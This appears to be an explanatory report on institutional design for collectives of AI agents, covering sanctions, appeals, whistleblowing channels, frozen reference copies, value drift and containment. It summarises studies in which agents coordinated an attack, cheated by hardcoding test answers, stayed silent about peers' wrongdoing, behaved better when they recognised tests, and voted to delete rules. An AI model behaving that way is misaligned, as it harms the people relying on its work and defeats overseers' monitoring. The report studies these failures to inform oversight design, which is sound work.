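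The software's refusals are unsurprising, since its designers programmed them. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and still need to test whether they do under stress. That is fair, but some of the tests were easy. The language model made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty, and all were true, so the software never had to reject a false one. No agent had a reason to look for a way around the rules, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. The software also had access to the true state of its simulated world, whereas a company's software may have only a record that somebody reported a delivery.

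### When is a sanction worth using?

Sanctions are still necessary for acts that software can't recognise in advance. The ICML 2026 paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that sanctions need to be interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. It also warns of "punishment cascades" and failures to repair relations afterwards.

An AI collective should explain its penalties, keep them proportionate, and be able to reverse them. If an agent loses access without an explanation, its operator may fix the wrong fault. If the penalty for a formatting error is deletion, operators will hide such errors. Checkers also make mistakes, so wrongly accused agents need a way to be reinstated.

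But the same conditions help an agent that is looking for loopholes. It can work out from a clear threshold how much it can get away with, and a reversible penalty lets it try again. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their scheme. In their market, a firm that went two rounds without a violation could earn a credit that reduced its penalties, so it might collude, behave for two rounds and then collude again. An institution can limit this by keeping the record of a violation after the penalty ends, and by preventing violations wherever a single one would do permanent damage.

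Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, makes a broader case for shared institutions. In *What Is Law?* (2012), she and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that ordinary people do much of the enforcement of rules, for instance by refusing to deal with a cheat. Losing one customer does a dishonest shop little harm, but losing a hundred can ruin it. Customers will act together only if they agree on what counts as cheating, and a court or similar authority can give them a common answer.

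In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compare instructions for AI to contracts, since neither can cover every situation. A company that tells a human buyer to get the lowest price doesn't need to add "without bribing anyone", because the buyer knows the norms and laws around the job. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell argue that AI agents also need to be able to fill such gaps using a community's norms.

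A common answer helps only if members are willing to act on it. In the public-goods game, most models had a clear way to punish free-riders but tended to give rewards instead. Operators could program agents to boycott offenders, but enforcement would then depend on the operators. Agreement can also strengthen a bad norm. According to Törnberg, the agents in the Hugging Face incident developed shared conventions and divided up the work, which helped them attack. Hadfield explains why agents need a common standard, but agreement among the agents isn't enough to make that standard good.

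### What can operators do with agents that they can't do with people?

Agents lack some human motives, but researchers can study and control them in ways that would be impossible or unethical with people.

A judge can't hear a case afresh, but an operator can restore an agent to its earlier state and repeat the decision with one detail changed. Marsden and colleagues did this with the sabotage cases. They compared 44 pairs of runs that differed only in whether an extra witness had seen the crime, and the saboteurs made identical decisions in each pair. Adding the witness raised the number of culprits the tribunal correctly named from 0 to 16 in 107 cases, and the tribunal named nobody falsely. Those agents followed fixed programs, but a language model may answer differently each time, so an operator needs many reruns to tell the effect of a changed detail from chance.

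Reruns are also easy to abuse. If a checker has a 10% chance of approving a bad piece of work each time, and its decisions are independent, an operator who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one approval. The rules should therefore fix the number of reruns in advance and require every result to be counted.

**Institutions can test members without their knowledge.** Employees notice tests and warn their colleagues, but an operator can erase an AI agent's memory of a planted case so that one test doesn't alert it to the next. If an agent passes 300 independent tests, its error rate on that kind of case is probably below 1%. This estimate doesn't hold if the agent recognises tests and behaves better in them, and Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that models can do so.

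Jurors can't forget a rumour when told to, but software can keep one from reaching an AI checker. When the mining tribunal had no usable physical evidence but could consult the settlers' beliefs, it blamed the wrong cause in 60 of 102 cases. Without access to those beliefs, it blamed no wrong causes but left all 102 cases unexplained. Hiding beliefs can also remove useful evidence, because the useful witness's testimony in the other experiment reached the tribunal through the same channel. Operators need to test what each kind of evidence adds before withholding it.

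**Experiments can compare identical populations under different rules.** Törnberg points out that human institutions differ in their members, resources and history as well as their rules, so it is hard to tell what the rules contributed. Giving the same agents the same tasks under different rules, as in the market study, largely removes that difficulty. He adds that such experiments can measure whether agents keep to the goals people set, but can't show whether those goals are legitimate. The results may also go out of date quickly. Llama and o1-mini behaved very differently in the same game, so operators should probably repeat the comparison whenever they change the base model.

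## Who hears an appeal from outside the collective?

Auditors and reviewers check the work assigned to them. In an *appeal*, the person who lost a decision asks a higher body to reconsider it. Suppose an insurance company's AI agent refuses a claim for water damage because it thinks the pipe had leaked for months. An auditor who samples one claim in a hundred probably won't see this one. But the customer knows that the pipe burst overnight, and has good reason to appeal.

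### What do losers know?

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that appeals let society use what the parties know about mistaken decisions. Losing parties can often tell when a decision was wrong, and they have more reason to appeal a wrong decision because they are more likely to win. The higher court can therefore correct many errors while hearing only some of the cases.

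Suppose agents make 1,000 decisions, each with one loser, and 100 of the decisions are wrong. If losers appeal 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, they file 80 appeals against wrong decisions and 90 against right ones. About 47% of the 170 appeals concern errors, compared with 10% of all decisions. A checker who picked decisions at random would have to examine about 800 to find 80 errors.

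The appeal body doesn't have to be more accurate than the agents it corrects. Suppose it is also right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. Among the appealed cases, it corrects 72 of the 80 errors and wrongly reverses 9 of the 90 sound decisions, which leaves 37 wrong decisions instead of 100. If it reheard all 1,000 cases, it would correct 90 errors and introduce 90 new ones, leaving the total at 100. In this example, all the benefit comes from losers choosing which cases to bring.

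Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, asks whether making the first court more accurate might be better than adding appeals. In the example, the agents would have to cut their error rate from 10% to 3.7% to match the results of the appeals. That might be easy if a better model is available. If not, holding 170 extra hearings may be easier.

Appeals can also improve the first decisions. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, describes them as a threat to adjudicators who would otherwise decide badly. A judge who expects an appeal may decide correctly in order to prevent it, which saves the cost of a second hearing. An AI adjudicator that gets no feedback from its reversals lacks this incentive, so its operator would have to use the reversals to retrain or replace it.

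Unless readers can appeal as well as authors, a journal's appeals process will correct false rejections but leave most false acceptances in place. Authors have a reason to appeal when the journal rejects a sound paper, but not when it accepts a flawed one.

### What if appealing costs nothing?

The selection depends on what an appeal costs. In *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996), Shavell gives the condition. Let $R_c$ be what a loser can expect to gain from appealing a wrong decision, $R_n$ the expected gain from appealing a right one, and $c$ the cost of an appeal. Losers appeal all the wrong decisions and none of the right ones if

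$$R_c > c > R_n$$

If 1,000 euros are at stake and the appeal body is right 90% of the time, $R_c$ is 900 euros and $R_n$ is 100. An appeal that costs 300 euros in lawyer's time is then worth bringing only against a wrong decision. In practice, losing parties differ in what they know and what they stand to gain, which is why the earlier example has 90 mistaken appeals. But if an AI agent can write an appeal for one euro, every losing party has reason to appeal. The share of appeals that concern real errors then falls back to 10%, and the appeal body does no good on balance.

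Shavell replies that a fee can restore the selection. Here, any fee between 99 and 899 euros would work. But a flat fee of 200 euros would stop everyone with a claim worth 150 euros from appealing, even those certain to win.

Refunding the fee to winners mostly solves this. Someone with a wrongly refused claim of 150 euros has a 90% chance of winning it and a 10% chance of losing the 200-euro fee, so they gain 115 euros on average by appealing. If the agent was right to refuse the claim, those odds are reversed and they lose 165 euros on average. The remaining problem is that some people can't afford to pay the fee upfront.

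The court can also screen appeals before it hears them. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) concludes from a simple model that there should be no appeal when the chance of success is below some threshold. When the chance is moderate, the court should first decide whether to hear the case, and when the chance is high, the loser should be able to appeal directly. An AI screener could do this preliminary review with very little compute. But if it runs on the same base model as the agent that made the decision, it will tend to dismiss appeals about the mistakes they share, and those appeals most need an outsider.

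Schwartz also criticised Shavell's assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. If only wronged losers appealed, a judge could reverse every decision without reviewing the case. But once losers noticed this, they would all appeal. Shavell replies that it would look unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason for reversal. An AI judge trained on past appeals might learn to treat an appeal as evidence of error without ever saying so. Operators could test for this by including appeals against decisions they know to be sound.

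### What does "outside" require?

The collective must not be able to appoint, pay, instruct or alter an outside appeal body, as with an external auditor. The body needs access to the record of the decision, kept where the agents can't change it, because otherwise it can only compare the two sides' accounts. It also needs the power to reverse the decision.

Human institutions meet these conditions to different degrees. An *ombudsman* is an official who investigates complaints about a public body or an industry. A *whistleblower channel* lets insiders report wrongdoing that they would normally have to keep secret.

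| | Appeal court | Ombudsman | Whistleblower channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a case | Usually the party that lost | Someone with a complaint | An insider who has seen wrongdoing |
| Independence | The lower court doesn't choose the judges, though the government often does | Varies with who appoints and funds the office | Weak within the organisation, stronger at a regulator |
| Access to the record | Gets the record of the trial | Can usually ask for the files | Starts with whatever the insider can show |
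| Power to reverse | Yes | Most can only recommend, though some can bind a company | None, unless it leads to someone who has that power |

An appeal court does best on these criteria, but it can't help if the person harmed doesn't know about the decision. If the insurer's agent secretly adds a surcharge for customers who rarely complain, those customers won't know there is a decision to appeal. Another agent working on the same accounts might notice the surcharge, so it would help if that agent could report it to someone outside the collective.

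### Agents as whistleblowers

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent that wants to report its producer should first go to the company's own compliance staff. If the matter is urgent or the staff fail to act, the agent can go to an independent auditor or a regulator. The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers similarly requires reporting channels inside an organisation and to an outside authority. It also requires that someone investigate the reports and that whistleblowers have protection from retaliation.

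A report counts as protected whistleblowing only if the agent had legitimate access to the information and alleges serious wrongdoing through an authorised channel. The claim must also be coherent and consistent with the most reliable evidence, such as logs. This consistency requirement is meant to screen out false reports, but it will also screen out true ones if the producer has falsified the logs.

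The institution then replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym and locks the real one in a vault that only designated investigators can open. This makes sense for an employee, who might otherwise lose her job, but it protects an agent less, because the producer can retrain the base model so that all copies report less, without knowing which copy reported it. Slavkovik and colleagues note that producers can monitor and modify an agent's internal operation, and have several incentives not to build machines that inform on them. They also ask whether the directive protects a developer who builds such a machine.

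### Do agents report what they refuse to do?

A company might reduce reporting without intending to. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations with a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists, all running on the same model. Training rewarded every agent for the group's result. The researchers tested ten versions of the model, saved at different points in training, in three staged scenarios, with 30 runs per version in each.

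In one scenario, engineer agents had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report for a product that could catch fire. At least 99% refused in every version. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68% at training step 50 to 36–38% at steps 165–170. It then rose back to 68% at step 190 and ended at 53% at step 200.

In another scenario, accomplices run by saved versions of the same model pressed the other agents to join a cyberattack modelled on the Hugging Face incident, but none did. An agent reported the plan to the evaluation team in 77% of runs at step 50, 20% at step 100, and 3% or less from step 150 onwards. Agents still considered raising the alarm in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, so they evidently knew it was an option. In the third scenario, which involved taking control from humans, reporting was near zero from step 100.

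Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't test this. They also didn't train the same model to work alone on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether group rewards contributed to the decline. But the results do show that an agent can refuse to join an attack without reporting it, and refusing alone does nothing to stop the others.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether agents report a cheating colleague. The researchers gave teams of three agents coding tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass all five. In 140 of the teams, a scripted fourth member announced in the team chat that it had cheated by writing the expected answer into its code. The researchers told half of these teams that a human auditor reviewed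 the chat.

The announcement made no reliable difference. In their final reports to the user, 31.0% of agents that expected an auditor mentioned the cheating, compared with 29.0% of the rest. Reporting varied far more by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the cheat in at least 90% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 86.7%, and the other five models in 20% or fewer. One of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never read the message.

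The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. If this pattern holds generally, a team that runs entirely on a model prone to cheating may have no member that would report cheating, which is another reason to mix models.

The auditor in this experiment could read the chat, but the agents couldn't write to the auditor directly. A better test of an outside channel would give half the agents an address for reports and tell them what its owner can do about the reports. Some results suggest that agents might use such an address. When they thought an auditor was reading, 6.3% of agents posted about their own tasks, compared with 3.2% otherwise. Most of the 68 posts in the experiment pointed out the faulty test, and 12 addressed a "team lead" who wasn't in the chat.

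### From staged scenarios to real work

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) cautions that a model which misbehaves in a controlled, adversarial test won't necessarily do so in deployment. But agents might well report wrongdoing less often in real work than in tests, because staged wrongdoing is usually obvious and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Zarov and colleagues cite experiments in which more complex tasks and more alternatives to reporting made single agents less likely to blow the whistle, and real jobs tend to have both. They also note that no agent alerted a human during the Hugging Face incident itself. That is only one case, involving different models, but it looks more like the later versions of their model than the earlier ones.

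Both studies measured reporting when there was something to report, so they don't show how often agents would accuse the innocent. That rate could easily determine whether a channel is usable. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, of which 100 involve serious wrongdoing. If they report 60% of those and only 0.1% of the harmless tasks, the outside body gets about 1,060 reports, of which about 6% are justified. The share was much higher for appeals in the earlier example (47%) because the losers knew their own cases and had something to lose by appealing without good reason. An agent loses nothing by reporting, so screening has to filter out most of the unjustified reports.

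### Can people do the judging?

Several proposals leave the final decision to people. In Ruan and Zhang's constitution for agents, human adjudicators can see the audit trail and the voting record, but can't make the rules for particular tasks or carry out the work. If they fail to act on a warning, software freezes the suspect work, which helps when people are too slow to respond. Ruan and Zhang also propose penalising the agent's owner, but a penalty doesn't pay a customer's refused claim, so the customer also needs a way to get the decision reversed.

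Human judges are more realistic for appeals than for routine checks because there are fewer appeals. A person who spent 20 minutes on each case would need about 57 hours to hear the 170 appeals in the example and 333 hours to review all 1,000 decisions.

Törnberg recommends appeals against the decisions of AI editors, but warns that they may reproduce existing biases unless they are genuinely independent. Suppose the appeal body in the example is another AI model, as accurate as before, but its errors have a correlation of 0.56 with those of the first agents, the average Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models from different developers. The appeals then leave about 72 wrong decisions instead of 37. A human judge can inherit the same bias if she reads only a similar model's summary of the case.

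### Harm from many agents at once

Appeals work best when there is one decision to reverse. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether someone harmed by the combined result of many agents' actions can reach anyone with the authority to correct it. He cites simulated markets in which pricing algorithms learned, without communicating, to charge more than competitive prices. If this happened with real shops, 10,000 customers might each pay 3 euros too much. Each sale would have been authorised by its operator, and each loss would be too small for the customer to pursue.

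The customers also might not realise they had lost anything. Baronchelli describes Project Deal, a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. In some runs, people were randomly assigned agents that used either a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, and gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings as the others did. Shavell's argument fails here because it relies on losers knowing more than the court.

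For harm of this kind, the outside body must be able to open a case without a complaint and compare records from many operators. Competition authorities already do something similar when they investigate cartels. Baronchelli would prefer several institutions with different powers, as markets have now, but he thinks we are more likely to end up with a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, and nobody who can settle disputes between the platforms.

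### Who checks the last checker?

An outside body can also be corrupt or mistaken, so it seems to need a checker too, and so does that checker. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) suggests that this chain of checkers could be closed into a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, and a third watches the second. The first guard also watches the third, so there is no need for a fourth.

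He says the circle works if being watched makes each guard behave truthfully. That is a lot to assume, because the three guards could agree to share the treasure. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being corruptible. If the chances are independent, all three are corruptible one time in 1,000. But if the guards are AI agents on the same base model, all three could be corruptible as often as one time in ten. A circle of agents therefore needs different base models at the very least, and it still has no remedy if all the agents go wrong together.

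Hurwicz has other ways to end the regress. One is a physical device that needs no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Software that blocks forbidden payments is similar, but someone has to be able to change it, and that person needs watching. Another way is to have a guard whose ethics rule out corruption and who has the power to influence others. Hurwicz calls such people "intervenors" and thinks they exist but may be rare. An AI developer might hope to train an AI intervenor, but would need a way to tell whether the training had worked.

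His most useful answer is that voters can be the last guards. If the police are corrupt and their elected supervisors ignore it, citizens can vote the supervisors out. Citizens suffer from bad policing, so they have a selfish reason to act and don't have to be unusually honest. He also mentions an agency where staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Judicial officials from outside the scheme exposed it with a sting operation that advanced their own careers.

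This is a good argument for ending the chain of appeals with people, even if they are no wiser than the agents. When an insurer's agent wrongly refuses a claim, it harms the customer but may lose nothing itself. People can also take the operator to court, or vote for a government that will regulate it.

But the operators whom Törnberg would hold accountable shouldn't be the last check on their agents' errors. An insurer saves money when its agent wrongly refuses a claim, so customers need to be able to appeal to a court or regulator that doesn't share in the savings.

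Voters are a slow and imprecise check. They can't hear individual appeals, they may not notice small harms, and removing a minister doesn't compensate anyone. They also may not support the rules. Hurwicz gives the example of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which the authorities could never enforce effectively.

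## Can a collective correct its values as well as its facts?

A court that hears an appeal needs a standard to judge the decision by. Every institution described so far has one. Scientists check claims against nature, judges check rulings against the law, and auditors check accounts against invoices and receipts. Developers run tests, and Wikipedia editors read the cited sources. These standards can be incomplete or wrong, but they mostly stay the same when an institution's members change their minds. If a company spent 9,000 euros and everyone in it came to believe it had spent 900, the bank statement would still show 9,000.

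A collective can't check its values against a record the way it can check its accounts against a bank statement. If a purchasing agent gradually stops asking its manager about large orders, no invoice can prove that it should have asked. Someone has to decide how cautious the agent should be, and the collective needs a way to keep to that decision and to change it if it was wrong.

### Four possible standards

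A *charter* is a written statement of what the agents should aim at and what they may do. People can read it, argue about it and amend it, but someone has to interpret it, and the details matter. In Abdullah X's experiment with the restricted file, the agent broke the rule in 12.0% of runs when nobody had told it the rule and in 7.0% when it had a brief version. A detailed version, which also explained that converting the file didn't lift the restriction, prevented every violation. A charter therefore works best in situations that the people who wrote it foresaw.

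An operator can also keep a *frozen copy* of an agent, saved before deployment and never updated, and give the copy and the working agent the same test cases. If their answers differ, the working agent has changed.

A third standard is whatever most members think. The philosopher Christian List describes a study of multiple-choice exams in which the most common answers in a class scored much better than the average student (interview in Franklin and Rachman, *Q&A*, 2026). Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. The majority of 101 independent voters is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. So the majority view is a good standard only while most members' judgment is still sound.

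Finally, people can judge cases that the charter doesn't cover, and they can decide that the charter itself is wrong. But they are slow, they disagree with each other, and they may get used to whatever the agents do.

How well each standard works depends on what has gone wrong.

| Standard | One member departs from the charter | Most members drift together | The charter is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
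| Written charter | Works if the checker interprets it correctly | Fails if the checkers' interpretation drifts too | Enforces the mistake |
| Frozen copy | Works | Works once the drift is large enough | Preserves the mistake if the copy shares it |
| Majority of members | Works | Fails, and may single out members that haven't drifted | Works only if most members see the mistake |
| Human judgment | Works if people look | Works if people look and haven't drifted too | Can work, but people may share the mistake |

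### When everyone drifts together

Suppose a company has 100 purchasing agents and ten AI checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent at 0 asks a manager about every risky order and an agent at 1 never asks. All the agents and checkers start at 0 and drift upwards by 0.1 a week, perhaps because they learn from a shared memory. One check raises an alarm if any agent is at least 0.5 from the group's median, and another does so if any agent is at least 0.5 from a frozen copy.

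| Week | Position of every agent | Distance from the median | Distance from the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 (alarm) |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The check against the frozen copy fires in week five, but the check against the median never fires, even in week ten, when no agent asks about anything. If a single agent had stayed at 0, the median check would have flagged that agent in week five and none of the other 99.

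The copy has to stay frozen for this to work. If the operator replaces it with a current agent every four weeks, the distance never exceeds 0.4 and the alarm never sounds. An operator could easily make this mistake in good faith by comparing each new version only with the one before it.

### What does a frozen copy cost?

The check measures how far the agents have moved, but not whether they have improved. Suppose the agents read that one of the company's suppliers uses forced labour, and stop buying from it. The frozen copy lacks this information and would still place the orders. If software restores the old version after an alarm, the company starts buying from that supplier again and loses anything else the agents have learned. It would be better to pause the affected orders and have a person review the change.

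*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gives some idea of the trade-off. Agents repeatedly improved a program for solving tasks, guided by different values. When the agents could revise their values, the values that had led to the best results did worse and those that had led to the worst results did better. Freezing the values would therefore have protected the best ones but kept the worst ones too. (The study measured performance on tasks, so "best" doesn't mean morally best.)

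The frozen copy may also be wrong from the start. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played people with assigned value profiles. By the stricter measure, only 1.9% of these characters drifted in their values during conversations on GPT-4o, and 6.4% on Gemma-4-E4B. But compared with their assigned profiles, the characters on every model shifted towards survival-oriented values, which distorted the population. Drift was measured from each character's first two conversations, so the drift figures miss any distortion already present then, and comparison with a frozen copy would miss it too.

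### Do groups pull a deviating agent back?

In most experiments on this question, agents can only talk or see each other's choices, and no institution corrects them. The agents often conform, which can bring a deviating agent back into line but can also lead the others to follow it.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 agents using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent learned what the others supported and chose a side. Agents had no memory of earlier steps. If $m$ is the share supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, the chance that an agent chose A closely followed

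$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the model follows the majority and $h$ measures its own leaning towards A.

A fairly small difference in the agents' own leaning can determine whether a group corrects itself or gets stuck. Suppose $\beta = 2$. If an agent would choose A 77% of the time in an evenly divided group ($h = 0.3$), the formula predicts that the group will return to A even if everyone starts at B. If an agent would choose A only 69% of the time ($h = 0.2$), the formula predicts that a group starting with 90% support for B will settle at about 94% support for B.

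With Gemma 3 27B, over 60% of the opinion pairs were in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On a question about gender identity, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they had gone. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it goes against its own leaning, but its new opinion isn't necessarily wrong.

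In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put five agents with extreme views into a population of 104 and simulated an election. Average opinion moved 2.8 to 2.9 points towards the extremists on a seven-point scale with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but only 0.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

However, Chen and colleagues compared these results with a survey taken before any interaction, not with a population that talked without extremists. In a simulated financial crisis, the agents shifted almost as much with one extremist as with ten (2.80 and 2.83 points). One extremist may be enough to cause the shift, or the agents might have shifted just by talking about the crisis.

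A repeated game in which players could cooperate or cheat provides better evidence, because the researchers also ran it without agents that always cheated. Adding these agents lowered the cooperation rate from 95.4% to 83.0% with GPT-5.5, and from 77.9% to 65.4% with GLM-4.7. Only five of the 104 players always cheated, so their own moves would account for at most about 5 points of either drop, and the other agents must have cooperated less too. Neither this study nor the one with stubborn agents could show a group reforming a deviant, since the deviants were instructed or programmed not to change.

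Agents with assigned opinions can give them up when they talk to others. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave agents opposing positions on a contested policy. In the five models tested without discussion, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds. With discussion, GPT-4.1 agents stayed in separate camps, Claude Sonnet 5 agents partly did, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents abandoned their camps. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer model will hold its position better, or learn how it behaves in a group by testing it alone. (Changing one's mind after a discussion may also be reasonable.)

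Agents also learn norms by watching each other. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents saw invented histories of how their group had treated outsiders. With all fifteen models, agents showed almost no favouritism if their group had treated everyone equally, and favoured outsiders if their group had done so. After a betrayal, a signal of the group's norm repaired relations, but an apology from the offenders didn't. This kind of learning might therefore bring a deviant back in a group with good norms, but it could also corrupt a good newcomer to a group with bad ones.

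These norms can develop without anyone writing them down. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Flint Ashery and colleagues in which populations of models developed shared conventions and collective biases, and a minority could shift a population to a new convention.

Some values seem to resist this pressure better than others. *ValueFlow* (2026) measured 56 values on the small model Qwen3-8B and found that peers had less influence on widely shared values, such as true friendship and self-discipline, than on values such as preserving a public image. For facts, at least, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that unanimous peers were more effective at moving models from right answers to wrong ones than from wrong answers to right ones.

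### What if the agents retrain themselves?

The agents in these experiments changed only what they expressed, but some agents also learn from their own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of such agents can't stay safe without outside information. Suppose agents produce a certain careful refusal once in 1,000 outputs, and the next round of training uses 1,000 of them. There is about a 37% chance that the training data contains no such refusal, in which case nothing in that round directly reinforces it. Rare but important behaviour can fade over many rounds.

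Wang and colleagues let two small systems of agents based on Qwen3-8B learn from themselves for 20 rounds. The system that retrained its model responded more harmfully to adversarial requests, with average harmfulness rising from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale of 1 to 5. The system that accumulated shared memories lost its resistance to such requests more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a related danger, in which some agents find that breaking a rule benefits them and others imitate them.

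The claim that such decline is inevitable seems too strong. The mathematics shows that a closed system can't gain information about human values, but the system could in principle keep what it has. The paper derives a loss by assuming that behaviour missing from the training data becomes less likely. It also relies on striking posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, including some in which agents adopted an invented religion. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studied Moltbook more systematically and found that the average content settled quickly while individual posts remained varied. It measured what agents wrote about rather than their values, so it doesn't rule out a shared drift in values.

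Wang and colleagues propose, but did not test, comparing the agents with the original base model every few rounds and restoring an earlier version if the agents have moved too far from it.

### What happened when researchers added rules?

A few studies did test institutions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents shared a fishery that would collapse if they caught too much. They could write laws as short programs and vote on them, and software enforced the laws that passed. When fish were plentiful, self-government made the whole community's survival 22.5 percentage points more likely. When there were too few fish for everyone to survive, the advantage disappeared.

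The agents' votes also depended on how the software presented a proposal. A law to remove a member passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member, and 55% of the time when the removal came later. This makes a vote a less reliable measure of what the majority values.

A rule can also get lost even if no agent's values have changed. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this *constraint drift* in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. For example, a user may tell a coding agent not to delete files outside one folder. The agent summarises this for a second agent as "clean up irrelevant files", and the second agent follows that instruction and deletes something important. Changing the second agent's values wouldn't help, because it never received the rule.

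The proposed solution is to store the rule outside the conversation and have software check every critical action against it. Li and colleagues tried a simple version on 4,979 recorded tasks in which agents handled private information.

| Check | Tasks with a leak in the final answer | Tasks with a leak between agents or into shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% |
| Final answer only | 2.9% | 68.8% |
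| Every message and memory entry | 2.9% | 4.6% |

Someone who checked only the final answers would have thought the problem was nearly solved. But this was a replay of old recordings, so the agents could not react to the checks or find a way around them. The strictest version tested also removed all the information that the final answers were allowed to contain.

Abdullah X also tested an institution, but only one agent made decisions in that experiment. None of these three studies made a whole population's values drift and then measured whether an institution detected the drift. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) addresses a version of this problem by examining whether agents could keep each other aligned through enforcement while their preferences mutate.

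### When the charter is wrong

An institution can follow its procedures and still preserve a terrible wrong. Dred Scott, an enslaved man, sued for his freedom in Missouri in 1846 because he had lived where slavery was illegal. A jury freed him in 1850, but the state's supreme court reversed the verdict. He sued again in federal court, and in 1857 the US Supreme Court ruled against him seven to two. It held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories.

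The case had lawyers on both sides, several levels of appeal, written reasons and published dissents. Chief Justice Roger Taney argued that the court had to read the Constitution as people understood it when they adopted it, even if public opinion had changed since. He was using something like a frozen copy. Benjamin Curtis, one of the dissenting judges, pointed out that some states let free Black men vote when the Constitution was adopted, so even the frozen copy didn't clearly support Taney's claim.

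Overturning the Dred Scott decision took a civil war and two constitutional amendments. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and in 1868 the Fourteenth gave citizenship to everyone born in the country and subject to its laws. Further appeals under the old law would have kept reaching judges bound by the same decision.

A collective of AI agents therefore needs some way to change its charter, but letting the members amend it creates another problem. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated society, the starting constitution says it is not final and lets agents "evolve, fork, rename, or redefine themselves". *Internal vs. External* (2026) asks agents to propose amendments after reading how well their society has performed. If the purchasing agents in the example could do this in week ten, they might vote to delete the rule about asking managers, and they would then comply perfectly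 with the charter without asking.

It seems safer to let agents propose amendments but leave the decision to people outside the collective. Agents may well be the first to notice that a rule is vague or harmful, because they work with it every day. Li and colleagues want repeated violations to prompt repairs to the rules, without letting agents silently rewrite a rule to get a better score. But people can be wrong too, as most of the Supreme Court was in 1857, so those who decide on amendments also need to hear from the people the rules affect.

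### Is it enough to contain bad values?

Perhaps institutions don't need to correct values. A bank doesn't have to make a dishonest clerk honest if he can't move money without a second signature. Pierucci and colleagues take roughly this view of AI agents, partly because an agent can behave well in training even if it has learned the wrong goal. They cite an experiment in which agents learned to play a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and kept running to the right.

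Containment worked well for Abdullah X. After the better of the two software guards blocked a prohibited attempt, the agent finished the task by a permitted route in 44 of 51 runs. The agent's values didn't have to improve for the work to get done safely.

The main objection is that checkers drift too. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group as Pierucci's paper, warns that supervising models are built like the agents they watch and can inherit their biases or influence each other. In the purchasing example, a checker in week ten would approve an order it would have stopped in week one. Testing agents and keeping those that pass may not help either. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports simulations in which tests could accidentally favour poorly aligned beliefs that had come to look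 aligned.

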